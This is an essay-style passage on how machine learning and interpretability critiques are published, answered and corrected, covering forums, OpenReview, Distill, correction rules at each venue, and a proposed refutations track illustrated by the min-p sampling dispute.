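Forum posts matter more in interpretability than in most of machine learning because many interpretability researchers read the same few sites. When Google DeepMind's team posted its negative results on sparse autoencoders, Marks objected on the same page and a team member replied there. The same exchange at a conference could have required two papers and taken most of a year.

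Forums also suit small replications. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a post by researchers formerly at the company Conjecture, described an early use of sparse autoencoders, but the code was proprietary. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced the part on simulated data and released new code. Lee Sharkey, who co-wrote the original post, answered the replicators' questions. A conference would probably have rejected the replication as too slight, but other researchers could use the code immediately.

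Schaeffer and colleagues are more worried about blogs and social media, where a critic's following can matter more than the argument. They also point out that authors can dismiss a critique as unrefereed while their own paper keeps the authority of peer review. On a specialist forum, knowledgeable readers may catch mistakes, but nobody has to check a post, and an unknown critic may get no response.

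### Public comments on OpenReview

OpenReview is the only one of these channels where an uninvited critique appears next to a conference paper's reviews. Whether an outsider can comment there depends on the venue and the date.

*Hands-Off or Hands-On?* (2026) describes ICLR as one of the few machine learning conferences that allow public discussion during review. Under the 2027 guidelines, ICLR lets outsiders make a comment visible to everyone, or only to the reviewers, area chairs or programme chairs. Authors do not upload the final version until February, so a comment can still change what gets published.

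The rules for commenting after publication are harder to establish. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025) reports that NeurIPS allows signed comments after it announces decisions, but the conference's 2026 handbook does not mention them. ICML began publishing the reviews of accepted papers in 2025, but its 2026 author instructions do not provide for outside comments. TMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions* covers comments during review but not after publication.

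| Venue | During review | After the decision |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2027 | Anyone logged in can comment under their own name for about two weeks | Existing comments stay online; no stated rule on new ones |
| ICML 2026 | Closed to outsiders | Reviews of accepted papers are public; no stated rule on comments |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Closed to outsiders | Reviews of accepted papers are public; signed comments allowed, according to Rao and colleagues |
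| TMLR | Named users can comment, and anyone can volunteer to review | Papers and reviews stay public; no stated rule on new comments |

Unusually, TMLR lets critics who notice a relevant submission volunteer as anonymous reviewers, and the action editor decides whether to accept them. Reviewing gives a critic more influence than commenting would, but only before publication.

Requiring names probably discourages many critics. Rao and colleagues surveyed 2,385 people in 2025, and only 24% were comfortable commenting under their own name on papers they had neither written nor reviewed. Another 44% would comment only anonymously, and 32% were not comfortable commenting at all. They describe ICLR as allowing anonymous comments, but ICLR's 2027 guidelines prohibit them. One argument for requiring names is that 30 respondents mentioned noisy or aggressive comments without being asked about them.

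About 30% of the authors surveyed said that comments from people other than their reviewers had helped them improve a paper, compared with about 60% in a similar survey in 2013. Even so, more than 80% of respondents wanted to allow public comments at least after acceptance. The invitations went to people involved in ICLR 2025, so the survey probably missed some researchers who avoid the conference because its reviews are public.

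A comment during review can also fail to affect the decision. Rylan Schaeffer posted one arguing that an ICLR 2025 submission had suppressed contrary evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the area chair rejected the submission but was overruled, and that ICLR then selected it as a spotlight, a distinction for highly rated papers. They concede that such stories probably have another side. More generally, in their experience, finding and demonstrating a deep flaw takes much longer than a few weeks, so the best critiques will often arrive after the discussion has closed.

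### Distill's discussion article

In 2019 the online machine learning journal Distill tried publishing criticism and replies together. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collected six comments on a recent preprint by Andrew Ilyas and others. Adversarial examples are images altered so slightly that people don't notice, but a classifier gets them wrong. Ilyas and colleagues argued that the alterations often work by changing "non-robust features", patterns that people cannot see but that do help identify the object.

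Chris Olah, one of Distill's editors, invited the commenters. Some were already working on the results and others were experts in the subject. Several ran new experiments, some for weeks, and the original authors answered every comment. The discussion appeared three months after the preprint, and each comment had its own citation entry.

In one of the main experiments, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image until a classifier mistook it for the next class on a list, then labelled it as that class. A picture that looked like a dog would be labelled "frog". A new classifier trained only on these apparently mislabelled pictures still did much better than chance on ordinary ones. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran independently reproduced the effect, although both had been sceptical.

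Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, then looked for adversarial examples that contain no useful pattern. The method was to alter an image so that one classifier mistook it for the target class while ten others still recognised it. These are the results for one type of alteration, with ten classes, so guessing would give 10%:

| | Standard method | Nakkiran's method |
|---|---|---|
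| Fools the classifier it was made for | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Also fools a newly trained classifier | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on ordinary images after training on the altered ones | 23.7% | 2.5% |

The last figure is below chance because the new classifier had learned the shifted labels, so it labeled dogs as frogs. Some adversarial examples are therefore "bugs", quirks of one classifier from which another classifier learns nothing useful.

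Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), the original authors, agreed in *Discussion and Author Responses*. They listed "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the claims they had not meant to make. They had meant that fixing bugs would not get rid of adversarial examples, because some come from useful features, and they promised to make this explicit in the paper. Nakkiran's result is consistent with that argument but contradicts a literal reading of their title, so they were at least partly responsible for the misunderstanding.

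In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested another explanation, that when the wrong labels are random, the alterations may add faint traces of ordinary, visible features that match the new label. Goh found that with random labels, such traces could account for an accuracy of at least 23.5%, out of 88%, but found no sign of the effect when the labels followed a fixed rule, as in the dog and frog example. The original authors replied that they had designed the fixed-rule version partly to exclude this explanation.

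A right of reply does not guarantee an answer to every point. Nakkiran had also called the paper's definition of non-robust features vacuous, because by that definition every dataset has them. The reply to Nakkiran does not address this objection.

Schaeffer and colleagues report that Nakkiran's comment has only 2% as many citations as the original paper. This is some evidence of low visibility, but the ratio is a poor measure of how many readers know about the criticism. People cite the original for its method, its general idea and the disputed claim, and they can cite the discussion as a whole instead of a single comment. Distill published the comment but not the original paper, so someone who downloaded the preprint would not see the comments beside it. Distill went on hiatus in 2021, so critics can no longer publish there.

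### Comments in the Transformer Circuits Thread

Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread prints comments and replications inside the paper they discuss. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store more features than they have dimensions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They invited comments from outside researchers with whom they had discussed early results, and printed the comments at the end of the paper with their own responses.

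Researchers at Redwood Research, OpenAI and DeepMind reported reproducing several of the main results. The Redwood group added that the conditions under which features share a dimension depended heavily on the network's activation function, the nonlinear step applied to each unit.

Tom McGrath of DeepMind worked out the smallest case exactly. The network compresses two features, x₁ and x₂, into one number and then tries to recover both:

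h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, x̂₁ = ReLU(w₁h), x̂₂ = ReLU(w₂h)

Elhage and colleagues compared solutions that keep one feature and drop the other, such as weights of (1, 0), with solutions that store both with opposite signs, (1, −1). McGrath found that when both features are important and usually present, the best weights can be nearly equal, at about (0.71, 0.71). The network then outputs the average of the two features as its estimate of each.

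To see why, suppose both features are always present and vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1. The average total squared error is 1/3 for weights of (1, 0) or (1, −1), but 1/12 for equal weights. When features are rare, opposite signs work better because usually only one feature is present and the network recovers it exactly. Elhage and colleagues replied that they had not realised equal weights could be a solution for uncorrelated features. McGrath's analysis left out the constants that the full network can add to its outputs. With these constants, keeping one feature and always outputting 0.5 for the other also gives an error of 1/12 here.

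Readers of *Toy Models of Superposition* therefore see the replications and the missed solution without searching for them. But the authors chose the commenters, who were mostly enthusiastic about the work. The format is good for attracting replications and extensions, but it is less likely to attract someone who thinks the whole approach is mistaken. Distill's version was more independent because an editor chose the commenters.

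### Contacting the authors first

A critic can learn a lot by writing to the authors before publishing. Ilyas and colleagues gave Nakkiran details of the original experiments and explained the two views they were contrasting. The comment could therefore address both what they meant and what many readers had understood.

The original authors may also notice mistakes in the critique. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a refutation of *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, a paper on defending classifiers against adversarial examples. The critics first claimed the defence was not robust, then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. Sending the original authors a draft will not always expose such errors, but few people have a stronger reason to look for them.

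The main drawbacks of consulting the original authors before publication are delay and a loss of independence. While the critic waits, the authors may revise the paper or prepare a public defence. A junior researcher may also feel pressure to soften criticism of a well-known group. Cooperation can also hide a disagreement from readers, as happened with the dispute over the word "illusion" after Geiger became a coauthor of the subspace patching critique.

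A reasonable compromise is for the critic to send the original authors a complete draft, ask them to point out factual errors, and set a publication date. The critic can then print or link to their reply without giving them a veto. At a conference with anonymous review, the critic has to leave any acknowledgment of their help out of the submission and add it after acceptance.

### How critiques fail

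Some critiques refute a claim the authors never made. Quoting the disputed sentence helps, but the claim often differs between the title, abstract and main text, as it does in the adversarial examples paper. A critic can avoid much of this problem by saying which version of the claim the experiment tests and whether the authors endorse that version.

A paper can also claim too little to refute. Schaeffer and colleagues quote Nicholas Carlini's criticism of InstaHide, a method for training on private images, whose authors called it private without defining the word. Carlini argued that nobody could write a paper claiming to break InstaHide, because an attack needs a definition to break. In such a case, the critique should focus on the missing definition. If critics instead run an experiment based on their own definition, the authors can easily reply that they meant something else.

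Comparisons fail when the critic has not tuned the criticised method properly. If a method loses with its default settings, its supporters can reply that nobody competent would use it that way. Supporters of sparse autoencoders made a similar reply to AxBench. Critics can guard against this by asking the method's developers for their preferred settings before running the comparison.

An overstated title can discredit a sound result. Jørgensen and Hansen, for example, claim more for sparse autoencoders in their title than their experiments show. Nakkiran's title, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, is blunter but still accurate, because "Too" allows for the features that Ilyas and colleagues had found.

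## Correcting a paper after publication

If a critique persuades authors that their paper contains a mistake, the last easy time to fix it is before they submit the camera-ready version. Even then, a conference may limit the changes. In 2024, NeurIPS advised authors to add or modify no more than about 10% of the content at that stage. After publication, the rules depend on the venue.

| Where the paper is | How the text can change | Who can retract or withdraw it | What readers can see |
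|---|---|---|---|
| ACL Anthology | Authors send an erratum or a revised PDF | The Anthology, often with the editors or chairs involved | The original and the correction, side by side |
| TMLR | In exceptional cases, if the editors-in-chief agree | The authors or the editors-in-chief | A comment on the changes and every earlier version |
| ICML | With permission from the editor of that year's volume | The authors | A record of changes on GitHub |
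| NeurIPS | No clear published rule | No clear published rule | – |
| ICLR | No clear published rule | No clear published rule | – |
| arXiv | Authors upload a new version whenever they like | The authors | All versions, with dates |

### The rules at each venue

Small corrections are easiest at the ACL Anthology. Under its *Requesting Corrections* instructions, authors file a request on GitHub with the new PDF attached. For a revision, they also include a short, neutral summary of the changes, such as "Corrected a few citations". Staff try to process requests within four weeks. Authors can also add a coauthor this way without asking the conference's chairs. ICML, by contrast, did not allow new authors in the camera-ready versions of its 2025 papers.

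When the ACL Anthology retracts a paper, it strikes through the title and authors, removes the paper from its author pages, and stops supplying a ready-made citation. Removing the paper entirely requires a request from the organisation responsible for it, usually the ACL itself.

Authors who want to change a published TMLR paper have to tell the editors-in-chief what the change is and why they did not make it before publication. The editors may ask the paper's action editor whether the correction is right, or whether the paper needs a retraction or a separate follow-up instead. Authors should describe any significant change in a section titled "Post-Publication Changes", and the editors post a public comment about it. The editors can also retract a paper themselves.

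ICML's papers appear in the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR), which also publishes papers from other conferences. Anyone with a GitHub account can propose a fix when the title, abstract or author list on a paper's page does not match the PDF. To change the PDF, they need permission from the volume's editor and must report who gave it and in what circumstances. GitHub records the change, but PMLR's instructions do not include adding a notice to the paper's page.

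NeurIPS and ICLR do not seem to publish similar rules. ICLR's 2027 guidelines set out when authors can change the title or author list during review, but review takes place months before publication.

Authors can replace an arXiv preprint at any time without an editor's agreement, and nobody referees the new text. The preprint's main address then leads to the newest version, while older versions stay online, numbered v1, v2 and so on. Authors can explain the change in a comments field, but they don't have to. Withdrawing a preprint adds a version with a notice in place of the paper, and readers can still open the earlier ones. Neither replacing nor withdrawing a preprint changes the version in the proceedings.

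### Can the big conferences correct or withdraw a paper?

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the largest machine learning conferences generally have no way to attach an erratum to a paper. They also say that no editorial board can remove a clearly flawed paper after acceptance, and that nothing can compel authors to withdraw one.

They seem to be right about errata at NeurIPS and ICLR. For ICML, they leave out PMLR's procedure, which lets authors correct a published PDF. But the procedure replaces the file without attaching a notice, so people who read the old version may never learn that it changed. Authors must also reach the editor of that year's volume, possibly long after the conference.

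The evidence cited to show that nothing can compel withdrawal is thin. It comes from the 2025 NeurIPS guides for reviewers, area chairs and senior area chairs, who choose which papers to accept, so their guides are unlikely to contain rules about published ones. NeurIPS's *Academic Integrity in Research Paper Submissions and Reviews* (2024) is a better source. Under this policy, the programme chairs investigate misconduct, such as intentionally misrepresenting results, and the board votes on sanctions. The listed sanctions apply to people and include warnings, bans and reports to employers. Retraction is not listed, but the list ends with "Other action(s) as deemed appropriate", which probably lets the board order one. Because the policy is about misconduct, it offers little help with an honest mistake.

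ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* requires authors who discover an honest but significant error before the final version appears to tell the programme chairs promptly, and then correct or retract the paper. The rule does not cover errors discovered later, as many of those in outside critiques are. In 2025, ICML told authors that they could still retract a paper after the withdrawal deadline, but this advice was for authors who wanted to retract.

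During final checks for its 2026 conference, ACL found over 100 accepted papers that cited nonexistent literature. An automated system flagged the references, people confirmed that they were invented, and ACL rejected the papers before publishing the proceedings. A conference can therefore remove an accepted paper without its authors' consent, at least before publication. ACL is not one of the three conferences that Schaeffer and colleagues name, and it made this decision after they had written their paper.

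An independent analysis after the 2025 NeurIPS conference found invented references in at least 53 accepted papers. According to Fortune (2026), some were real references with small changes, such as an extra coauthor, while others listed authors such as "John Smith" and "Jane Doe". The NeurIPS board replied that incorrect references did not necessarily invalidate a paper's content, but it did not say whether the authors would have to correct or retract anything.

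In *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, a contributor named Jessica argues that conferences should treat invented references as seriously as invented results. However, Jessica thinks that what happens to the 2025 papers matters less than whether NeurIPS makes clear that it will not tolerate such references in future.

Schaeffer and colleagues are therefore mostly right about honest mistakes in published papers, but they overstate their case on misconduct and on papers that have not yet appeared in the proceedings.

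They also give an example of a mistake that would suit an erratum. A 2020 OpenAI paper on training models to summarise text discussed best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and keeps the one that a scoring model likes best. The paper gave a formula for how far this shifts the model's outputs from their usual distribution:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Other researchers later showed that the formula gives only an upper limit. For example, if a model always writes the same answer, picking the best of four changes nothing and the true value is 0, but the formula gives about 0.64. By then, several other papers had relied on the formula. Schaeffer and colleagues did not know of anyone who had checked how the correct value would affect the original results.

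### A reversed caption

The ICLR paper on subspace patching, by Makelov and colleagues, contains a much smaller mistake in the caption of its main results table. The table shows how much each patch reduces the model's preference for the right name, and the caption reads "higher means less successful patch; 100% means no change". But the text defines the score, FLDD, as the share of the logit difference that a patch removes, so a patch that changes nothing scores 0% and a more successful one scores higher.

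The numbers in the table agree with the definition:

| What the patch replaces | FLDD | Answers changed | What the caption would imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% | The most successful patch in the table |
| Nullspace part of the MLP direction | 0% | 0.0% | A large effect, though later components ignore this part |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% | The least successful patch in the table |

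The caption would be correct if the score were the share of the logit difference that remains after the patch. The caption may be left over from a draft that defined the score that way.

The caption is correct in Makelov and colleagues' arXiv preprint, where it reads "higher means more successful patch; 0% means no change". Anyone who follows the ICLR paper's link to the full version will therefore find the correct scale. But the preprint dates from November 2023, before the conference, so it was not a response to the mistake in the proceedings. Submissions to ICLR 2024 were due in September 2023, so the authors may have fixed the caption in the preprint and overlooked the conference manuscript.

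The two versions also give different figures for the average logit difference, about 3.5 in the preprint and 3.3 in the ICLR paper, although their tables contain the same scores. Neither version explains this small discrepancy. A drawback of using a preprint as a correction is that when two versions disagree, readers cannot always tell whether the authors fixed an error, reran an experiment or made a new mistake.

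The copy on ICLR's proceedings site still has the reversed caption. The authors could ask the conference's organisers to replace the file, though there seems to be no set procedure. They could also add a note to the preprint, or comment on the paper's OpenReview page if it still accepts comments. Either would take a few minutes, but someone who downloads the PDF from the proceedings would not see the correction.

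The same mistake would be easier to fix in the ACL Anthology, where the authors could send a new PDF and a one-line summary. At ICML, they would need the volume editor's permission. TMLR might refuse, because it allows changes only in exceptional cases and a careful reader can work out the right scale from the definition. But a reader who trusts the caption would conclude that replacing the whole MLP layer works best, the opposite of what the paper found.

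### How authors have amended interpretability papers

In the disputes over attention, subspace patching and sparse autoencoders, authors have changed their claims by publishing new versions of their papers. Some added limitations or narrowed the abstract, and Heap and colleagues changed the title.

All of these changes are about what the results mean, so a new version was probably more useful than a list of errors. But a new version does not necessarily list what changed, so readers may have to compare the two texts.

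Formal corrections are also hard to count. A search for erratum notices would miss any PMLR paper whose editor approved a new PDF without adding a notice, and a search for changed files would include trivial fixes.

### Finding out whether a paper is disputed

A paper can be widely cited long after one of its authors has cast doubt on it. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a 2014 paper by Le and Mikolov on Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as vectors. It has nearly 14,000 citations, but Mikolov has said publicly that Le's results were not reproducible. Until Raff and Farris did so in 2023, readers had to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet.

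Citation counts are a poor guide because a paper that refutes another one usually cites it, which raises the count. The absence of a correction notice is also weak evidence that nobody disputes a paper, since a critique can succeed without leading to one. A reader who wants to rely on a result can check several places:

- The paper's page at the venue may show a notice that a saved PDF lacks. The ACL Anthology marks corrections there, but it does not update the file containing the full proceedings and cannot control what search engines display.
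- The OpenReview page may have comments, and for TMLR papers it has the full revision history.
- The arXiv page lists the dates of all versions. If there is a version later than the conference, it is worth comparing its abstract and limitations with the published ones.
- For ICML papers, PMLR's GitHub history shows whether someone has changed the files.
- Papers that cite the work may include critiques and replications. Words such as "reply", "revisiting" and "sanity checks" in their titles are a useful clue.
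- Forum posts may contain objections that nobody has turned into a paper.

Searching for later papers can reveal replies that a paper's reference list omits. For example, a search for papers that mention Makelov's work will easily find the reply by Wu and colleagues, which has Makelov's name in the title but is missing from the ICLR paper's references.

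## Proposals for a refereed conference track for critiques

Schaeffer and colleagues want NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR to referee critiques in a "Refutations and Critiques" track and link them to the papers they criticise. This would make critiques easier for readers to find. NeurIPS 2025 accepted the proposal in its position paper track, where authors argue for a point of view, so acceptance does not commit the conference to adopting it.

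They rejected the name "Reproducibility" as too narrow, because a result can be reproducible and still be described in a misleading way. One of their examples is model collapse, the prediction that generative models will degrade as they train on the output of earlier models. The papers that made this prediction assumed that each new model trains only on the output of the most recent one. Later papers, some by people behind the proposal, used a more realistic mix of real and synthetic data and found little or no degradation.

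### How the track would work

Reviewers would judge a critique by four criteria:

- It is rigorous, with experiments, proofs or reanalysed data that reviewers can check for themselves.
- It is substantive, meaning that it addresses a central claim, method or assumption and not a minor detail.
- It is constructive, and discusses the research rather than the people who did it.
- It is significant, which depends on how influential the criticised work is and how much the critique changes the field's understanding.

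The last criterion could do some harm because it gives critics a reason to claim that they have overturned something important, when many careful critiques show that a result holds in some conditions but not others. It also favours critiques of papers that are already influential, although a mistake is easiest to correct before anyone builds on it.

Reviewers might check that the criticised authors know about the objections and have had a chance to respond, and the organisers would probably invite those authors to take part in the review in some special capacity. Schaeffer and colleagues do not settle whether the criticised authors would have a say in the decision, or what would happen if they never responded. It seems best to publish their reply but give them no vote, since they know the work better than most reviewers but have an obvious interest in seeing the critique rejected.

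The conference would link each critique to the original paper, much as a journal links an erratum. Review might not be double-blind, because the evidence can include public exchanges such as GitHub discussions. Researchers could also criticise their own earlier papers, as Machine Learning Retrospectives invited them to do at ICML and NeurIPS in 2020.

### The evidence that critiques need their own track

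Schaeffer and colleagues admit that their evidence is mostly anecdotal, and many of the anecdotes are about themselves. They describe five disputes at some length, and in three of them the critics include people who co-wrote the proposal. Those three concern model collapse, an optimisation method that won an award at ICML 2023, and whether networks trained to navigate develop brain-like representations. The sample is therefore not neutral, though the critics may have been right each time.

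Critiques do get into main tracks. In an award-winning 2021 NeurIPS paper, Agarwal and others re-evaluated more than 16 prominent publications on deep reinforcement learning and concluded that many of the new algorithms were not the improvements they had seemed to be. In interpretability, ICLR accepted the critique of subspace patching and the study of autoencoders on random transformers, and ICML accepted the study of autoencoders with random parts.

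All three interpretability papers criticise a method or metric that many researchers use, which makes them easier to present as general contributions. The reply by Wu and colleagues answered one particular paper and came out as a preprint. The lack of refereed venues may therefore mostly affect short, specific critiques.

Looking only at accepted papers also misses the critiques that reviewers rejected or that nobody wrote. One researcher found that a new optimiser had beaten a badly tuned baseline, but posted the finding only on Twitter, saying the field would not value a paper about it. Schaeffer (2025) recalls in a blog post, *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, that after the refutation of the navigation papers came out, more than a dozen people wrote privately to say that they had failed to replicate the same work. ICLR's reviews are public, so someone could get better evidence by comparing reviewers'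 scores for critiques with those for other submissions.

Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that conferences could prevent the problem by improving ordinary review. NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, a tenfold rise in under ten years, and the number of qualified reviewers has not kept up. A separate track would give critics more time to find flaws, but it would need reviewers from the same overstretched pool.

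A blog post, *The illusion of peer review*, suggests a more drastic remedy, which would require authors to replicate a paper under review elsewhere before submitting their own. If the conference rejected the replicated paper, the replication could still appear in a refutations track or something similar. One reader objected that this would add a lot of work to a tight schedule. The requirement might also miss many of the papers that worry the post's author, which report their experiments accurately but overstate what those experiments show.

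### A sample submission on min-p sampling

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) wrote *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* as an example of a critique the track might publish. It critiques *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, which the conference selected for a talk. The dispute is about methods for selecting a language model's next word, not interpretability, but as in interpretability disputes, the two sides disagree about what the results mean.

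A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a sampler picks one at random. Raising a setting called the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, which gives more varied text but eventually produces gibberish. Some samplers limit the damage by excluding the least likely tokens. Top-p, a standard method, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least

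p_base × p_max

where p_max is the probability of the most likely token and p_base is a setting, often 0.05 or 0.1. Suppose the five most likely tokens have probabilities of 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%. Top-p with p = 0.9 keeps three of them. Min-p with p_base = 0.1 has a threshold of 8% and keeps only the first.

Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p improves the quality and diversity of text, especially at high temperatures. The critics concluded that the evidence does not support this. They examined human ratings, benchmarks, ratings by a language model, and figures on how many developers had adopted the method.

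The adoption figures were the clearest failure. The submission claimed 54,000 GitHub repositories with 1.1 million stars between them, but the numbers came from a search that returned many false matches. Three of the four reviewers and the area chair had praised the method's adoption. Nguyen and colleagues withdrew both figures.

The human ratings are less clear-cut. People had rated stories from min-p, top-p and plain sampling, which excludes no tokens, but the submission left out the ratings for plain sampling, a third of the total. The critics compared min-p with both alternatives at the settings meant to give more varied text. Min-p was significantly better in 5 of 12 comparisons, and in only 1 after they corrected for running 12 tests. But its average was higher in all 12, so these data are weak evidence of a small advantage. Readers of the submission could not have known that plain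 sampling beat min-p on 4 of 6 averages at the other settings.

In both analyses, even a highly significant difference could come from the particular stories rather than the samplers, because every participant rated the same three stories for each setting.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the critics compared the best score each sampler reached when they tried the same number of settings for each, including different temperatures, and found little difference for most models. Nguyen and colleagues instead compared samplers at fixed temperatures. With Mistral 7B, top-p scored 36.1% and min-p 35.2% at a temperature of 0.7, but at 1.5 top-p scored 0.7% and min-p 18.4%. Min-p's advantage at 1.5 matters only if the higher temperature has another benefit, such as more varied text, because someone who only wants correct answers can lower the temperature and use either sampler.

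Nguyen and colleagues ran a second human study after hearing the criticism, with complete stories and different software. These are the average ratings out of 10 at the settings meant to give more variety:

| Temperature | Top-p, quality | Top-p, diversity | Min-p, quality | Min-p, diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.20 | 6.53 | 7.33 | 6.63 |
| 2 | 1.37 | 1.37 | 6.03 | 7.80 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.27 | 1.30 |

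Min-p is far ahead at a temperature of 2. The critics reply that its ratings are lower there than at a temperature of 1, so users gain nothing by raising the temperature. The table shows its diversity rating rising from 6.63 to 7.80, but the critics believe the posted data give 5.80 for the second figure. If they are right, the higher temperature made the stories both worse and less varied. With the study's other settings, min-p's ratings hardly changed between the two temperatures.

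In a later version of the preprint, Nguyen and colleagues thank Schaeffer and Kazdan for constructive discussions but still give the figure as 7.80. They weaken their claim about the first human study, and for top-p in the language model's ratings they report the better of two results, where the original reported the worse. They still conclude that min-p "consistently outperforms existing methods in both quality and diversity".

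The authors changed parts of the paper between its acceptance and the conference. Schaeffer objects that reviewers never checked these changes, some of which the authors made without disclosing them. A track for critiques would not prevent unreviewed changes, but referees reading both papers could have asked for the second study's correct figure, which anyone with the data can calculate.

Min-p still seems to be a standard method despite the criticism. In *Min-k Sampling*, Ding, Li and colleagues call it mainstream, along with top-k and top-p. They propose a new sampler because they consider all three extremely sensitive to temperature.

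### Hostile critiques and mistaken ones

Schaeffer and colleagues expect some people to worry that the track would attract nitpicking, personal attacks or coordinated campaigns against well-known authors. They rely on the four criteria to keep these out, and want the criticised authors to be able to respond. Their own sample critique suggests that reviewers would still need to check tone and relevance. In it, they call the adoption figures "preposterous" and discuss what ICLR's reviewers and area chair got wrong. That discussion supports the case for a new track, but it has no bearing on whether min-p works, and a strict reading of the third criterion would exclude it. However, hostile critiques already appear on social media without any refereeing.

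Critiques can also be wrong, and the critics of *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* found that their own was. Schaeffer and colleagues respond that the track would need strict standards and perhaps several rounds of discussion between authors and reviewers. These measures would catch some mistakes, but a mistaken refutation in the proceedings would be as hard to correct as the paper it disputed and would carry more authority than a mistaken blog post. A conference that creates the track should therefore decide in advance how it will correct papers published there.

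Another risk is that main-track reviewers start telling critics to submit to the separate track instead. If hiring committees then value the separate track less, critics could be worse off. Schaeffer and colleagues want the two tracks to be equally prestigious, but a conference cannot guarantee that.

The best precedent for these proposals is the datasets and benchmarks track that NeurIPS created in 2021. NeurIPS said then that researchers had too little incentive to publish such work there, and that ordinary reviewing criteria might not suit it. Both arguments also apply to critiques. However, researchers who use a dataset usually cite it, so its creators get citations that critics may not.

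### Other fields and the conferences' response

Economics has a journal for critiques, the *Journal of Comments and Replications in Economics*, which publishes work on whether earlier results are correct, robust and generalisable. Schaeffer and colleagues mention it as a model but give no figures on how many papers it receives or how often people cite them, so the example is weak evidence that a dedicated outlet changes what researchers do.

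Software engineering has conference tracks for replications and negative results. The International Conference on Program Comprehension (ICPC) had one in 2026, and its *Call for Papers* also invites authors to write up the failed attempts that came before a published solution. The International Symposium on Software Reliability Engineering (ISSRE) has added a similar track. Its *Call for Papers* says that such tracks have received "overwhelmingly positive feedback", but this comes from organisers seeking submissions. These tracks show that a conference can referee such papers separately, but they are not meant for disputes about interpretation.

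The same is true of the reproducibility track at this month's NeurIPS. It meets part of the proposal by giving failed replications a place on the programme. But submissions must focus mainly on reproducibility, so the track is a poor fit for a paper that accepts the results and disputes the conclusion. The call for papers also includes no formal role for the criticised authors and no commitment to a link from the original paper. NeurIPS calls the arrangement an experiment, and neither announcement includes a commitment to repeat it in 2027.

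### What the track could do for interpretability

The dispute over subspace patching shows how a replication track would differ from a critiques track. Wu and colleagues got nearly the same results as the paper they criticise, so their reply would count as a successful replication. But their main argument is that "illusion" is the wrong word for those results, and that argument belongs in a critiques track.

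The proposed link would have led readers of the ICLR paper to the reply, which its reference list omits.

Peer review might also have caught the reply's mistaken footnote about rescaling, which appeared in the published preprint even though the critique's authors had commented on a draft. Comments from the criticised authors therefore don't replace independent referees who check the calculations.

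Referees could not have settled the argument over the word "illusion", because it is partly about definitions. If the track accepted such a critique, readers might take the acceptance as a ruling against the original paper. Reviewers could reduce this risk by asking critics to quote the disputed sentence, list the results they accept and name a result that would change their minds. In the min-p dispute, this would probably have separated the question of which sampler can reach the best score at any temperature from that of which is better at a high temperature. If critics cannot name a result that would change their minds, the conference could label the paper as an argument about definitions and publish the original authors' reply with it.
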